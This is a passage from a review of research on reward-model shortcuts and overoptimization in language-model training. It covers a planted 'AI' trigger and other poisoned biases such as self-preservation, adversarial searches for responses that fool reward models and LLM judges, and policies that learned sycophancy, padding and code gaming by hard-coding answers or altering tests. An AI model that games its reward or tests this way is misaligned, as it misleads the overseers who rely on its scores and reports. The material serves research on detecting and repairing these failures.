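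The share of winners containing "AI" was close to the maximum possible at every n, so the reward model must have ranked almost all the "AI" responses above almost all the others. A bonus of about 0.6 points for the word is too small to explain this. Candidates with "AI" in the main experiment scored 8.5 points higher on average than those without it (6.57 against −1.91), so most of that gap must have come from differences in quality.

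Hahm and colleagues checked this by swapping in four public reward models that had not been trained on the policy's data. They also trained three reward models on the same tampered data using methods meant to make them robust. The win rates below come from the pairs with similar content, and the mean scores come from the best-of-n candidates. Each reward model has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a row.

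| Reward model | "AI" version wins, similar content | Mean score of candidates with "AI" | Mean score of candidates without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, tampered data | 76.9% | 6.57 | −1.91 |
| InfoRM, tampered data | 87.0% | 4.59 | −0.65 |
| WARM, tampered data | 96.8% | 3.41 | −1.33 |
| RRM, tampered data | 62.6% | 1.33 | −3.75 |
| Skywork, public | 24.2% | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| SARM, public | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
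| URM, public | 12.9% | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM, public | 30.3% | 2.44 | 1.42 |

All four public reward models scored the "AI" version lower on average when the content was similar, yet the share of "AI" among the winners rose with n for all four. A feature's growing share among the winners is therefore not enough to show that a reward model favors it.

The robust methods failed for another reason. They address faults in how a reward model learns from its data, but here the data themselves tied the word "AI" to quality. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, which can cancel errors that differ between them. But all of them had learned from the same pairs, and WARM favoured "AI" most consistently. InfoRM discards information that doesn't help predict the preference label, but in these data the word did. RRM adds artificial pairs in which the losing response comes from a different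 prompt. This weakened the bias most, to 62.6%, but even in the enlarged dataset "AI" appeared only in the preferred response in 10.3% of pairs and only in the rejected response in 4.1%. In best-of-n, the share of winning responses containing "AI" rose almost identically for all three methods.

Further experiments separated the policy's contribution from the reward model's and showed that most of the effect came from the link between "AI" and quality in the policy's own outputs. When Hahm and colleagues retrained the policy so that responses with and without "AI" were about equally good, best-of-n no longer raised the share of responses containing the word. When the "AI" responses were only slightly better, the share still rose from 11.0% to 33.2%. They also used reinforcement learning to train two ordinary policies against reward models that had learned from the tampered data. The share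 rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one policy and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, far less than the rise from 19% to 100% in the main experiment.

Brand promotion, political propaganda and expressions of self-preservation spread in the same way as "AI", and there were nine such biases in all. The researchers deliberately built each link and made the "unbiased" responses bad, so the experiments don't show whether ordinary training produces links this strong.

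### When a larger n lowers accuracy

Researchers can measure the harm without identifying any feature of the responses when the problems have checkable answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Their main reward model came from the OpenAssistant project, and they chose it because it outperformed two newer reward models of similar size. The test problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (assorted reasoning tasks).

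| Benchmark | Peak accuracy, reward model | At n = 512, reward model | At n = 512, reward minus penalty | At n = 512, penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The reward model's accuracy rose with n, peaked and then fell, and on BigBench-Hard it almost vanished. The fall isn't inevitable, since the averages that Yano and colleagues reported rose steadily.

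The penalty in the last two columns is what Yu and colleagues call caution. They trained a small network to reproduce one of the reward model's hidden layers, using only ordinary responses to GSM8K problems. The network should reproduce the layer well for similar text and badly for unusual text, so they subtract its squared error, times a constant, from the reward. To win, a response then needs both a high reward and hidden-layer activations like those of ordinary responses.

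The results suggest that many of the wrong winners were unusual in the reward model's internal representations. On BigBench-Hard, choosing the most ordinary response and ignoring the reward worked best, so the score did more harm than good there at large n. These results don't identify a shortcut, because an unusual response could be rambling, repetitive, oddly formatted or simply in another style, and a researcher would still have to read the winners to find out. The penalty can help a researcher choose which ones to read first.

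### The winners after a correction

After a researcher removes a known shortcut from the reward, best-of-n can test the repair by showing whether the new winners are better and what else has changed. Lamparth and colleagues ran this test on a published length correction, which fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. The correction worked as measured by the correlation between reward and length. With responses to all AlpacaEval prompts pooled, the average size of that correlation across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

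Best-of-n, however, only compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four leading reward models had gone from favouring long answers to favouring short ones, and in three of them the new correlation with length was stronger than the original. On GSM8K the error went the other way. All five reward models ended up favouring longer answers, the four leading ones more strongly than before.

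Suppose the reward rises by 0.2 points per 100 words among answers to the same prompt but by 0.6 across the whole dataset, because prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores. Subtracting 0.6 points per 100 words removes the trend across the dataset, but within each prompt it leaves a slope of −0.4, twice as steep as the original bias and in the opposite direction. If long answers mostly go with hard problems and low scores, as they might in mathematics, the slope across the dataset is negative, and subtracting it adds a bonus for length.

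The effect on quality was mixed. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two of the combinations Lamparth and colleagues tested and rose in two others. Accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 3.6 points in one combination. A second published correction, which removes a direction associated with the bias from the reward model's internal state, did better, improving results for four of the five reward models.

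Penalizing length might also favour flattery. In 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for model and prompt. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing reward-model biases and found none that reported enough about the untargeted features of a policy's outputs to rule out that reducing one bias had increased another.

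Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, go some way towards such a test. Their method applies to reward models that compute the score as r = w·h + b, where h is the model's internal representation of the response and w is a list of weights. For each named attribute, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, they estimate a direction C in which h changes along with the attribute, using natural differences between responses as well as controlled rewrites. They then replace w with

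w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C.

With λ = 0 nothing changes, and with λ = 1 the score no longer depends on movement along C. They choose λ separately for each attribute, picking the value that changes the scores most without reducing accuracy on held-out preferences by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, they apply the edits for the attributes that seem to influence its scores most, which requires no preference labels.

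One of Liu and colleagues' reward models, based on Mistral-7B, agreed with human voters on only 20.3% of pairs in a test set where style and preference conflict. Combining several edits to the model raised agreement to 56.1%, still not far above chance. They then used the original and edited versions for best-of-n with two small policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and also to train both policies. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the outputs. In both best-of-n and training, the edited reward made outputs less wordy and less sycophantic without losing quality.

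The comparison is useful because the results of selection and training agreed, unlike in the mimicry results for Claude 2. But the judge rated only quality, unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy, not confidence, which had risen under Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty.

### Features that selection cannot reach or nobody counts

All these winners came from policies that someone else had already trained. In the experiments on format, Llama-3-8B-Instruct used bold text in over 40% of its answers, so best-of-n had many bold answers to choose from. Zhang and colleagues also had a version of the model with only supervised training, which used bold text in 0.37% of its answers. For that policy, best-of-16 could put bold text in at most 5.8% of winners and best-of-64 in at most 21%, however much the reward model overvalued it. After reinforcement learning against a format-biased reward model,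 the same policy used bold text in 22.7% of its answers. Testing this reward model on the supervised policy with n = 16 would have shown bold text in few of the winners, despite the bias.

Counting a feature also requires someone to have thought of it. Hahm and colleagues knew to search for "AI" because they had planted it, but they also tried to detect the problem without that knowledge. For each of 200 prompts, they sampled 512 responses, split them into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half, and looked for a direction in a language model's hidden states that separated the two. They then checked whether fresh responses formed two clusters along that direction. The test flagged 50 prompts for the tampered policy and 2 for an ordinary one, and the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", the trigger. The test was crude, since only 44% of the flagged prompts contained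 the trigger, and it found 56% of all the prompts that contained it. It also identifies only the prompts, not the feature, so someone still has to read the two clusters and notice the word, or use a method that proposes features automatically.

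## Searching for responses that a reward model scores too highly

Best-of-n only returns responses that a policy already writes. To find other responses that a reward model overvalues, researchers can train a policy to look for them, steer a policy's choice of words, or score every possible answer of a given length. These searches easily find high-scoring responses, but showing that the responses are poor is harder because people can't read them all. The methods differ mainly in what they use in place of human readers to judge the responses.

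### A second reward model as the test of quality

The adversarial policy in Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, relies on a second reward model. Reward models trained on different samples of the data, or with different random seeds, tend to agree on responses like those in the training data, because the data constrain the scores there. They can disagree on unfamiliar responses, so a large gap between their scores is a sign that a response is unfamiliar. The argument is that unfamiliar responses are probably also poor, since the training data consist largely of competent answers.

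A large gap is not quite enough, because both models may like a response and differ only in how much. Bukharin and colleagues therefore ask for a response that the target model likes and the second model dislikes:

maximize E[R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)], subject to R₁(x, y) > T(x).

R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second model's, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold T(x) is the average score the target gives to the ordinary policy's responses to the same prompt. The weight λ is between 8 and 12, so once a response clears the threshold, the search mostly pushes down the second model's score. Responses below the threshold get a lower reward than any response above it. The objective has no KL penalty to keep the policy close to ordinary text.

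Three invented responses to a prompt with T(x) = 0 show why both the threshold and the large λ matter.

| Response | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − R₂ | R₁ − 10R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models like it, the target more | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| Only the target likes it | 0.5 | −2 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| Neither model likes it | −3 | −3 | 0 | 27 |

With equal weights, the search scores the first and second responses the same, although the first may be perfectly good. With λ at 10, it scores the second clearly higher, but without the threshold it would score the third highest, even though the target makes no error on it.

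Bukharin and colleagues train a policy with reinforcement learning, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and then filter the responses it wrote during training. They keep a response only if it clears the threshold and its value of R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. If those values are normally distributed, about one ordinary response in forty passes the second test.

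They measured the contribution of each part in a synthetic setting like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Under their stricter criterion, an attack succeeded if the proxy scored the response above the ordinary average while the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded in 93% of cases on training prompts. The rate fell to 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights, and zero without the threshold.

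Bukharin and colleagues also used the synthetic setting to test whether disagreement signals low quality. The correlation between R₁ − λR₂ and the gold score was −0.70 among responses from the adversarial policy, but only −0.05 among ordinary responses. Large disagreements are therefore informative, while small ones are close to noise, which is why they doubt the common practice of subtracting disagreement from the reward during ordinary training.

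### What the search found in three leading reward models

The real targets were Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model and two Nemotron reward models, one with 70 billion parameters (built on Llama 3.1) and one with 340 billion. An attack succeeded if the target scored the adversarial response above another response to the same prompt but a judge preferred the other one. Four annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which response, judged 50 samples per method. Two LLM judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it held in both. For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy against each target for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

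| Target | Adversarial policy, human judges | Adversarial policy, DeepSeek-R1 | Adversarial policy, Llama 405B | Overtrained policy, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The 24% from Llama 405B on the second target is far below the human figure. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial text may fool an LLM judge too, and the rule about both orders counts every inconsistent verdict as a failed attack. The target is also a Llama model, so it may share blind spots with the judge, though one low figure isn't enough to show that. With only the LLM judge as a reference, this reward model would have looked much sounder than it did to people.

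Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. The 70B model still gave high scores to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the 340B model rewarded text without punctuation. Transfer of attacks was weak for the Skywork model and absent between the two Nemotron models. The method partly explains this, because the attacks on the other two models used the 70B model as the second model and so selected responses that it scored low.

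The last column of the table matters most for inferring shortcuts from the outputs of training. Overtraining on the same reward models rarely led to responses that people judged worse. Its success rates of 18% to 24% are about what one would expect from a reward model's ordinary error rate on held-out pairs. In the synthetic setting, the overtrained policy met the strict criterion on only 1% to 3% of prompts. Bukharin and colleagues describe its responses as often good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. Overtraining thus exposed a preference for formatting, while the search on the same reward models found text that no user would accept.

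The comparison covers only one degree of overtraining, three times the best number of steps, and a longer run or a weaker KL penalty might have produced worse results.

### Retraining on the failures

Adversarial responses can also serve as training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired each one with an ordinary response that the target scored above average, marked the ordinary one as preferred, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preferences. They then trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it, and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Nobody had to label the new pairs, because the attack succeeded often enough that the researchers could safely assume the ordinary response was better.

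Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional one. In the synthetic setting, their best gold score was only slightly higher, so most of the gain came from a later and milder decline. Accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was nearly the same (84.0% against 83.3%), so a fixed test set again failed to show a difference that appeared in training. Using more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses resemble one another. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

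The overtrained policies had not written the prompt repetitions or unpunctuated text that the search found, so the added pairs probably didn't help by fixing weaknesses that ordinary training would have exploited. More likely, they taught the reward model to give lower scores to unfamiliar text in general. RRM, whose added pairs don't target any particular weakness, also did well in these tests. Adv-RM's training runs were still more stable than RRM's, so targeting specific weaknesses probably helped too.

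### Steering a policy whose answers are known to be bad

A second reward model is one way of knowing that a response is poor. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the source of the response instead. They train a policy on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it writes responses of the kind people rejected. A search then steers this policy towards the bad responses that the reward model scores highly. Their method, REFORM, works one token at a time (a token is a word or word fragment that the model handles as a unit). At each step the policy proposes its five likeliest next tokens, and the search picks the one that maximizes

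r(x, response so far + token) + α · log π⁻(token | x, response so far).

Here π⁻ is the misaligned policy, and α sets how much the search favours fluent text over a high score. The reward model learned to score finished responses, so its scores for partial responses are only approximate, though earlier work found them usable.

The procedure can also find good responses that the reward model scores too low, by steering a policy that was trained on the normal labels, and so writes good responses, towards them. Neither best-of-n winners nor the outputs of a policy trained against the reward model would reveal these errors, because optimization selects against such responses.

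Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on reward models trained on two safety datasets. They compared it with random rewording and with prompting a language model to vary attributes thought to influence the score. Both alternatives found bad responses that scored too high but mostly failed to find good responses that scored too low. REFORM found both, though it covered the bad responses less completely. Offering ten or more candidate tokens at each step improved coverage but made the responses less readable. Widening the search in this way makes its results less like what a policy would write.

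One of Pathmanathan and Huang's examples shows how hard it is to interpret a single failure. A user asks for help with a cyberattack on a bank. The dataset's preferred and rejected responses both comply, and the reward model scores them 3.3 and 2.1. The steered response refuses, but with erratic capitals and misspellings, and it scores −1.2. The reward model may be penalizing the messy text, or it may have learned from such data to penalize refusals. They say that their method finds failures but not the reasons for them. Identifying the reason requires a further analysis of attributes, which other researchers automate by evolving feature descriptions rather than responses.

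For retraining, they took the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ordered most confidently, since earlier work suggested that these have the most influence, and generated variants of both responses in each pair. This enlarged the datasets by about 10%, compared with an eightfold increase for RRM. On average, the retrained reward models were less affected by padding, repetition and misspelling, though slightly more affected by capitalized words. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell by 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.7 on the other. Updating the existing reward model on the new pairs alone lowered accuracy much more, from 69% to 52%, which is barely above chance.

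### Scoring every one-word answer

A computer can score every possible very short response, so it can find the highest-scoring ones without a search strategy. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 answers for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

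Two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. One put "love", its variants and the obscure word "sonder" at the top, and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other put "freedom" first and fragments of code last. Both ranked some words for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in the rejected responses of safety data, which would let the models use them as a shortcut for detecting harmful responses.

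The ten models also scored more than 7,000 things, people and concepts that visitors to a website had ranked in 1.8 million pairwise comparisons. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users. Ignoring ties, two reward models therefore put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, and a reward model and the users did so about 65% of the time. The users were self-selected and saw pictures, so they are a rough reference for human values, but the disagreement among the reward models doesn't depend on them.

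More frequent English words scored higher in all ten reward models when the prompt asked for the best thing ever, and in seven when it asked for the worst. Some of this could be because common words tend to be positive, but after an adjustment for sentiment the effect remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Being common does not make a word a better answer, so this preference for common words looks like a shortcut, presumably inherited from the pretrained language models on which the reward models were built.

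To search beyond single words, Christian and colleagues adapted an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens in a string, using the reward model's gradient to propose the swaps. On the smallest of the ten models, the best three-token answer to the "greatest thing" prompt scored 9.4, about twice the best single token's score. Several of the highest-scoring short strings included the asterisks that mark bold text, which hints at the format bias that best-of-n and controlled edits had shown in other reward models. The highest-scoring longer strings were often ungrammatical and contained emojis. Answers stressing that the question is subjective scored well for both the "best" and "worst" versions of the question.

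A one-word answer is far from what chatbots usually write. Christian and colleagues also looked at which tokens finished chatbots were most likely to produce for such a prompt, and these were mainly common openings such as "The". They say it remains unclear how the biases they found interact with the starting policy and the KL penalty in real training.

The search can also extend to meaningless text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that such text can outscore good reference answers on top-ranked reward models, although random text scores low.

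### A hacker and an auditor

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, replace the second reward model with a detector that learns during the search. One policy, the hacker, trains to score highly on a fixed reward model. A small network, the auditor, reads the reward model's internal representation of each response and estimates the probability that the response is genuinely good. The hacker maximizes

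r(x, y) + 0.5 · log A(x, y) − 0.1 · KL,

where A is the auditor's estimate and the KL term keeps the hacker near its starting point. The hacker therefore gains by finding high-scoring responses that the auditor still accepts, and the auditor keeps learning from the hacker's latest responses.

Not every high-scoring response is an example of the exploitation the auditor is looking for, so Beigi and colleagues rank the hacker's responses by (1 − C) · G. G is the amount by which a response outscores the human-preferred one, divided by the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. C measures how far the reward model's internal representation moves in the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the hacker's 4, so that G is 2. If C is 0.9, the hacker's response looks like more of what people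 liked, and the product is only 0.2. If C is 0.2, the product is 1.6, and the response is a likely example of exploitation.

In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains on the reward multiplied by a power of the auditor's estimate, so suspicious responses get little reward. This works only if scores are positive, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it. The usual reward model training loss doesn't fix the zero point, so it doesn't guarantee positive scores.

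Beigi and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy, length and "code gaming", in which a model passes visible tests by hard-coding answers or altering the tests. These are results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Length in tokens | Code gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
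| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Reward discounted by the auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Unlike Adv-RM's failures, the hacker's are readable, and an ordinary policy trained on the plain reward also reaches them, as the second row shows. The KL penalty probably explains part of the difference, as does the choice of tasks, since Beigi and colleagues picked ones where failures were already known to occur. The auditor can also separate exploits from genuine responses when their scores are nearly equal. Among 1,000 high-scoring responses, half of them exploits, the reward averaged 0.91 for the genuine ones and 0.89 for the exploits, while the auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 and 0.21. The reward model's internal state therefore contained information about the exploits that was missing from its score.

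### Errors that both reward models share

Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to its measure of quality, which misses biases that its two reward models share. Both models learned from the same kind of data, so they agree on a sycophantic answer and their disagreement can't be used to detect it. Bukharin and colleagues note the same limitation. The objective also pushes the search away from shared shortcuts. If flattery raises both scores by one standard deviation, then with λ at 10 it changes the adversarial reward by 1 − 10 = −9. The absence of flattery, length or lists from the search's results is therefore no evidence that the target doesn't overvalue them. This may also partly explain why overtraining brought out formatting and the search did not.

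The explanation fits the results, but testing it directly would require scoring the sycophantic responses with the second reward model, which the experiment doesn't do. The blind spot also can't be total, since retraining with Adv-RM undid about 60% of the rise in sycophancy.

How many errors two reward models share depends on their base models and training data. In the synthetic experiments of Bukharin and colleagues, the two reward models had the same base model and the same data and differed only in the random order of the training examples. A second model with a different base or different data should share fewer errors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma and found that, early in training, the Llama models favored words for agency and the Gemma models favored words for communion (connection with others). The difference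 shrank as preference training went on. More preference data therefore removes some of the disagreement that comes from the base models, but if the raters reward flattery, more of their data will teach both models to reward it too.

The auditor has a related weakness. Its examples of exploitation are responses that depart from people's preferences, so a response that exaggerates something raters did reward looks genuine to it. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need other remedies. People who judge the responses against an independent standard, such as checked facts, can catch what both reward models and the original raters missed.

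### Whether ordinary training would reach the same responses

A successful search proves that the reward model scores some responses too highly. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that a policy will normally not produce these responses, because best-of-n and the KL penalty both keep its outputs close to those of the starting policy. This is right for best-of-n, except when a weakness is common enough to appear among the samples. For reinforcement learning, it depends on whether the extra reward outweighs the KL penalty.

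Suppose that the starting policy omits all punctuation in one response in a million, and that doing so earns three extra points. By the reweighting formula, the ideal policy with λ at 0.5 omits punctuation about 400 times as often, which is only 0.04% of responses. With λ at 0.1, it omits punctuation nearly always. A real run, however, has to sample such a response first. If it draws 100,000 responses while the policy is still close to its starting point, the chance of getting at least one is about 10%.

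Training is much more likely to find a weakness if milder versions of it also raise the score. If leaving out a few commas already earns slightly more reward, training can reinforce that common habit and push it towards the extreme. Repeating part of the prompt is similar, since chatbots often restate a question before answering it. A long stretch of nonsense has no obvious milder version to start from, unless small slips already raise the score. A researcher who finds a weakness by search can therefore look for milder versions of it in ordinary samples, count them, and check whether they score higher than other responses to the same prompt. This takes much less compute than training a policy to see whether it uses the weakness, although only the training run can confirm whether it does.

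## How outputs change when a policy is trained on a reward model

Researchers study what an ordinary policy learns to write by saving copies of it during training, called checkpoints, and comparing their outputs. Changes between checkpoints are easy to measure, but their cause is harder to establish because training also changes outputs in ways unrelated to errors in the reward.

### Measuring drift

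The most direct method is to count a feature at every checkpoint. The researcher gives each checkpoint the same held-out prompts and sampling settings, beginning with the starting policy to get the base rate. Detecting small changes takes many prompts. Suppose closing offers rise from 12% to 15% of answers, with each checkpoint answering 500 prompts once. The standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points, so the rise could easily be chance. More prompts reduce the standard error, but they don't show whether a second run with a different random seed would drift the same way.

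A person or an LLM judge can look for features that nobody has thought to count by describing the differences between two responses to the same prompt, one from before training and one from after. Two responses from the same policy also differ, so some pairs should come entirely from the starting policy, to show how many differences the person or judge reports when the policy hasn't changed.

Researchers can also look for overoptimization without examining individual features, by scoring the same responses with the training reward and a stronger reference, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model. A widening gap between the two scores shows that something has gone wrong and roughly when, but not which feature is responsible.

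### How much of the reward gain came with length

By 2023, several research groups had noticed that responses get longer during RLHF, but they had mostly dismissed this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain came with the added length. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT (questions that need long answers, with human preferences), Stack (technical questions, with preferences inferred from upvotes) and RLCD (chatbot dialogues, with synthetic preferences).

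One study separated the effect of length from other changes by sorting responses into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket, it subtracted the starting policy's average reward from the trained policy's, then averaged these differences across buckets, giving more weight to buckets with more responses. The result is the reward gain among responses of similar length. Suppose short answers score 0 and long ones score 1 under both policies, and training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The average reward rises by 0.6, but the gain at similar length is zero.

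| Dataset | Mean length, before and after PPO | Total reward gain | Share of gain at similar length | The same share with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 0.82 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 tokens | 0.89 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 0.94 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

Almost all of the gain on WebGPT came from a shift towards longer answers. The 2% figure rests on few comparisons, because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few buckets contained responses from both policies. Singhal and colleagues therefore added the runs with a stronger KL penalty. The higher share on Stack doesn't mean that its reward model favored length less, since the starting answers were already close to the length limit. The method also attributes to length the effects of anything that comes with it, including useful detail that a short answer would have left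 out.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|.

L is a target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT. A 78-token answer therefore scores 0.5 and a 156-token answer scores 1, regardless of content. A panel of LLM judges compared each policy's answers with the starting policy's, and the table shows the share of comparisons each policy won.

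| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO with the length-only reward and no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of 8 responses from the starting policy | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. A preference for longer answers among the judges may be part of the reason, but it can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT the length-only policy won more often than the longest of eight responses, even though its responses averaged 118 tokens and the longest of eight averaged 141. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty matters because it discourages repetition and other unnatural padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with description. A policy can improve on a quality measure even when its reward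 contains no information about quality.

"A Long Way to Go" also tests whether changes to the training procedure can stop answers from getting longer. A stronger KL penalty, a cap on long outputs and a penalty on length all reduced the growth, but answers still ended up longer than the starting policy's, and some of these runs failed to raise the reward at all. Changing the preference data worked better on Stack, where pairs were removed until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting policy (148 tokens against 203), and the judges preferred them to standard PPO's 57% of the time. The same change failed on RLCD, where the new reward model's scores still correlated strongly with length (0.62, against 0.67 before).

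A reward model trained only on harmlessness gave the most useful contrast. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO against it did not lengthen the responses, so not every reward makes PPO lengthen text. The outputs of this run did eventually become strange in other ways.

### Wrongly credited criteria in rubric-based training

Since then, many developers have replaced the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. An LLM judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

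R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ.

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge credits it and 0 if not. Some rubrics also have negative criteria, for things a response should avoid. This reward comes from a prompted judge rather than a model trained on preferences, but a policy can exploit the judge's errors in the same way. Drift is also easier to study with this reward, because each point belongs to a criterion that another judge can check.

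In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. In each domain they ran the same training twice, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same responses against the same rubrics but was not used in training. Any gap between the training judge's grade and the panel's therefore comes from how they apply the rubric.

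The exploitation rate was measured at every 25th training step, using the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. It is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits 40 equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject the same 16, the rate is 40%.

| Run | Training judge's agreement with the panel | Exploitation rate | Growth in response length | Change in overall quality without a rubric (7-point scale) |
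|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Medical, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21%, no trend | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28%, no trend | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two rose together. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, showed the same pattern as the 7-billion-parameter policy. Their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

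The 39% rate in the first 25 steps mostly reflects the judge's ordinary mistakes, since the policy has had little time to adapt to them. Part of the later rise could come from slower progress. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 100 new criteria by chance between any two checkpoints. If it also rightly credits 150, the rate is 40%. If real progress slows and it rightly credits only 50, the rate is 67%, even though the policy has learned no new way to exploit the judge's errors. But chance errors don't accumulate, so they can't explain why the gap between the training reward and the panel's score kept growing.

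The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because a single dissenting panel member can clear a credit. They also compared the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of responses. The panel members and GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about equally well. They scored roughly 80 out of 100 on a measure that counts passes and fails equally, while GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. The panel's errors may therefore account for some of the 15–28% under the strong judge. The difference between weak and strong judges is more secure, and an outside benchmark supports it. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

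### Which criteria the policy exploited

For each of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the training judge had been fooled. Mahmoud and colleagues grouped these sentences into three types:

- In 36.0% of cases the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. For example, a criterion might require the response to recommend a blood test and explain why, and the response only recommends the test.
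- In 34.6% the judge credited something that the response never stated, usually because it could be inferred from the context.
- In 29.4% the judge matched too loosely. Most of these responses were on the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, in both domains and throughout training. The policy apparently wrote more text that came close to meeting a criterion, which a lenient judge credited, rather than finding one trick and repeating it. A feature count would have shown longer answers covering more topics, which could just as well be a real improvement.

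Even an accurate judge can only apply the rubric it has. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the starting policy on 85.8% of the medical prompts. Without them, it preferred the starting policy on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, by about one point on a seven-point scale, but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91). About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. Over training, the share of "presence" criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

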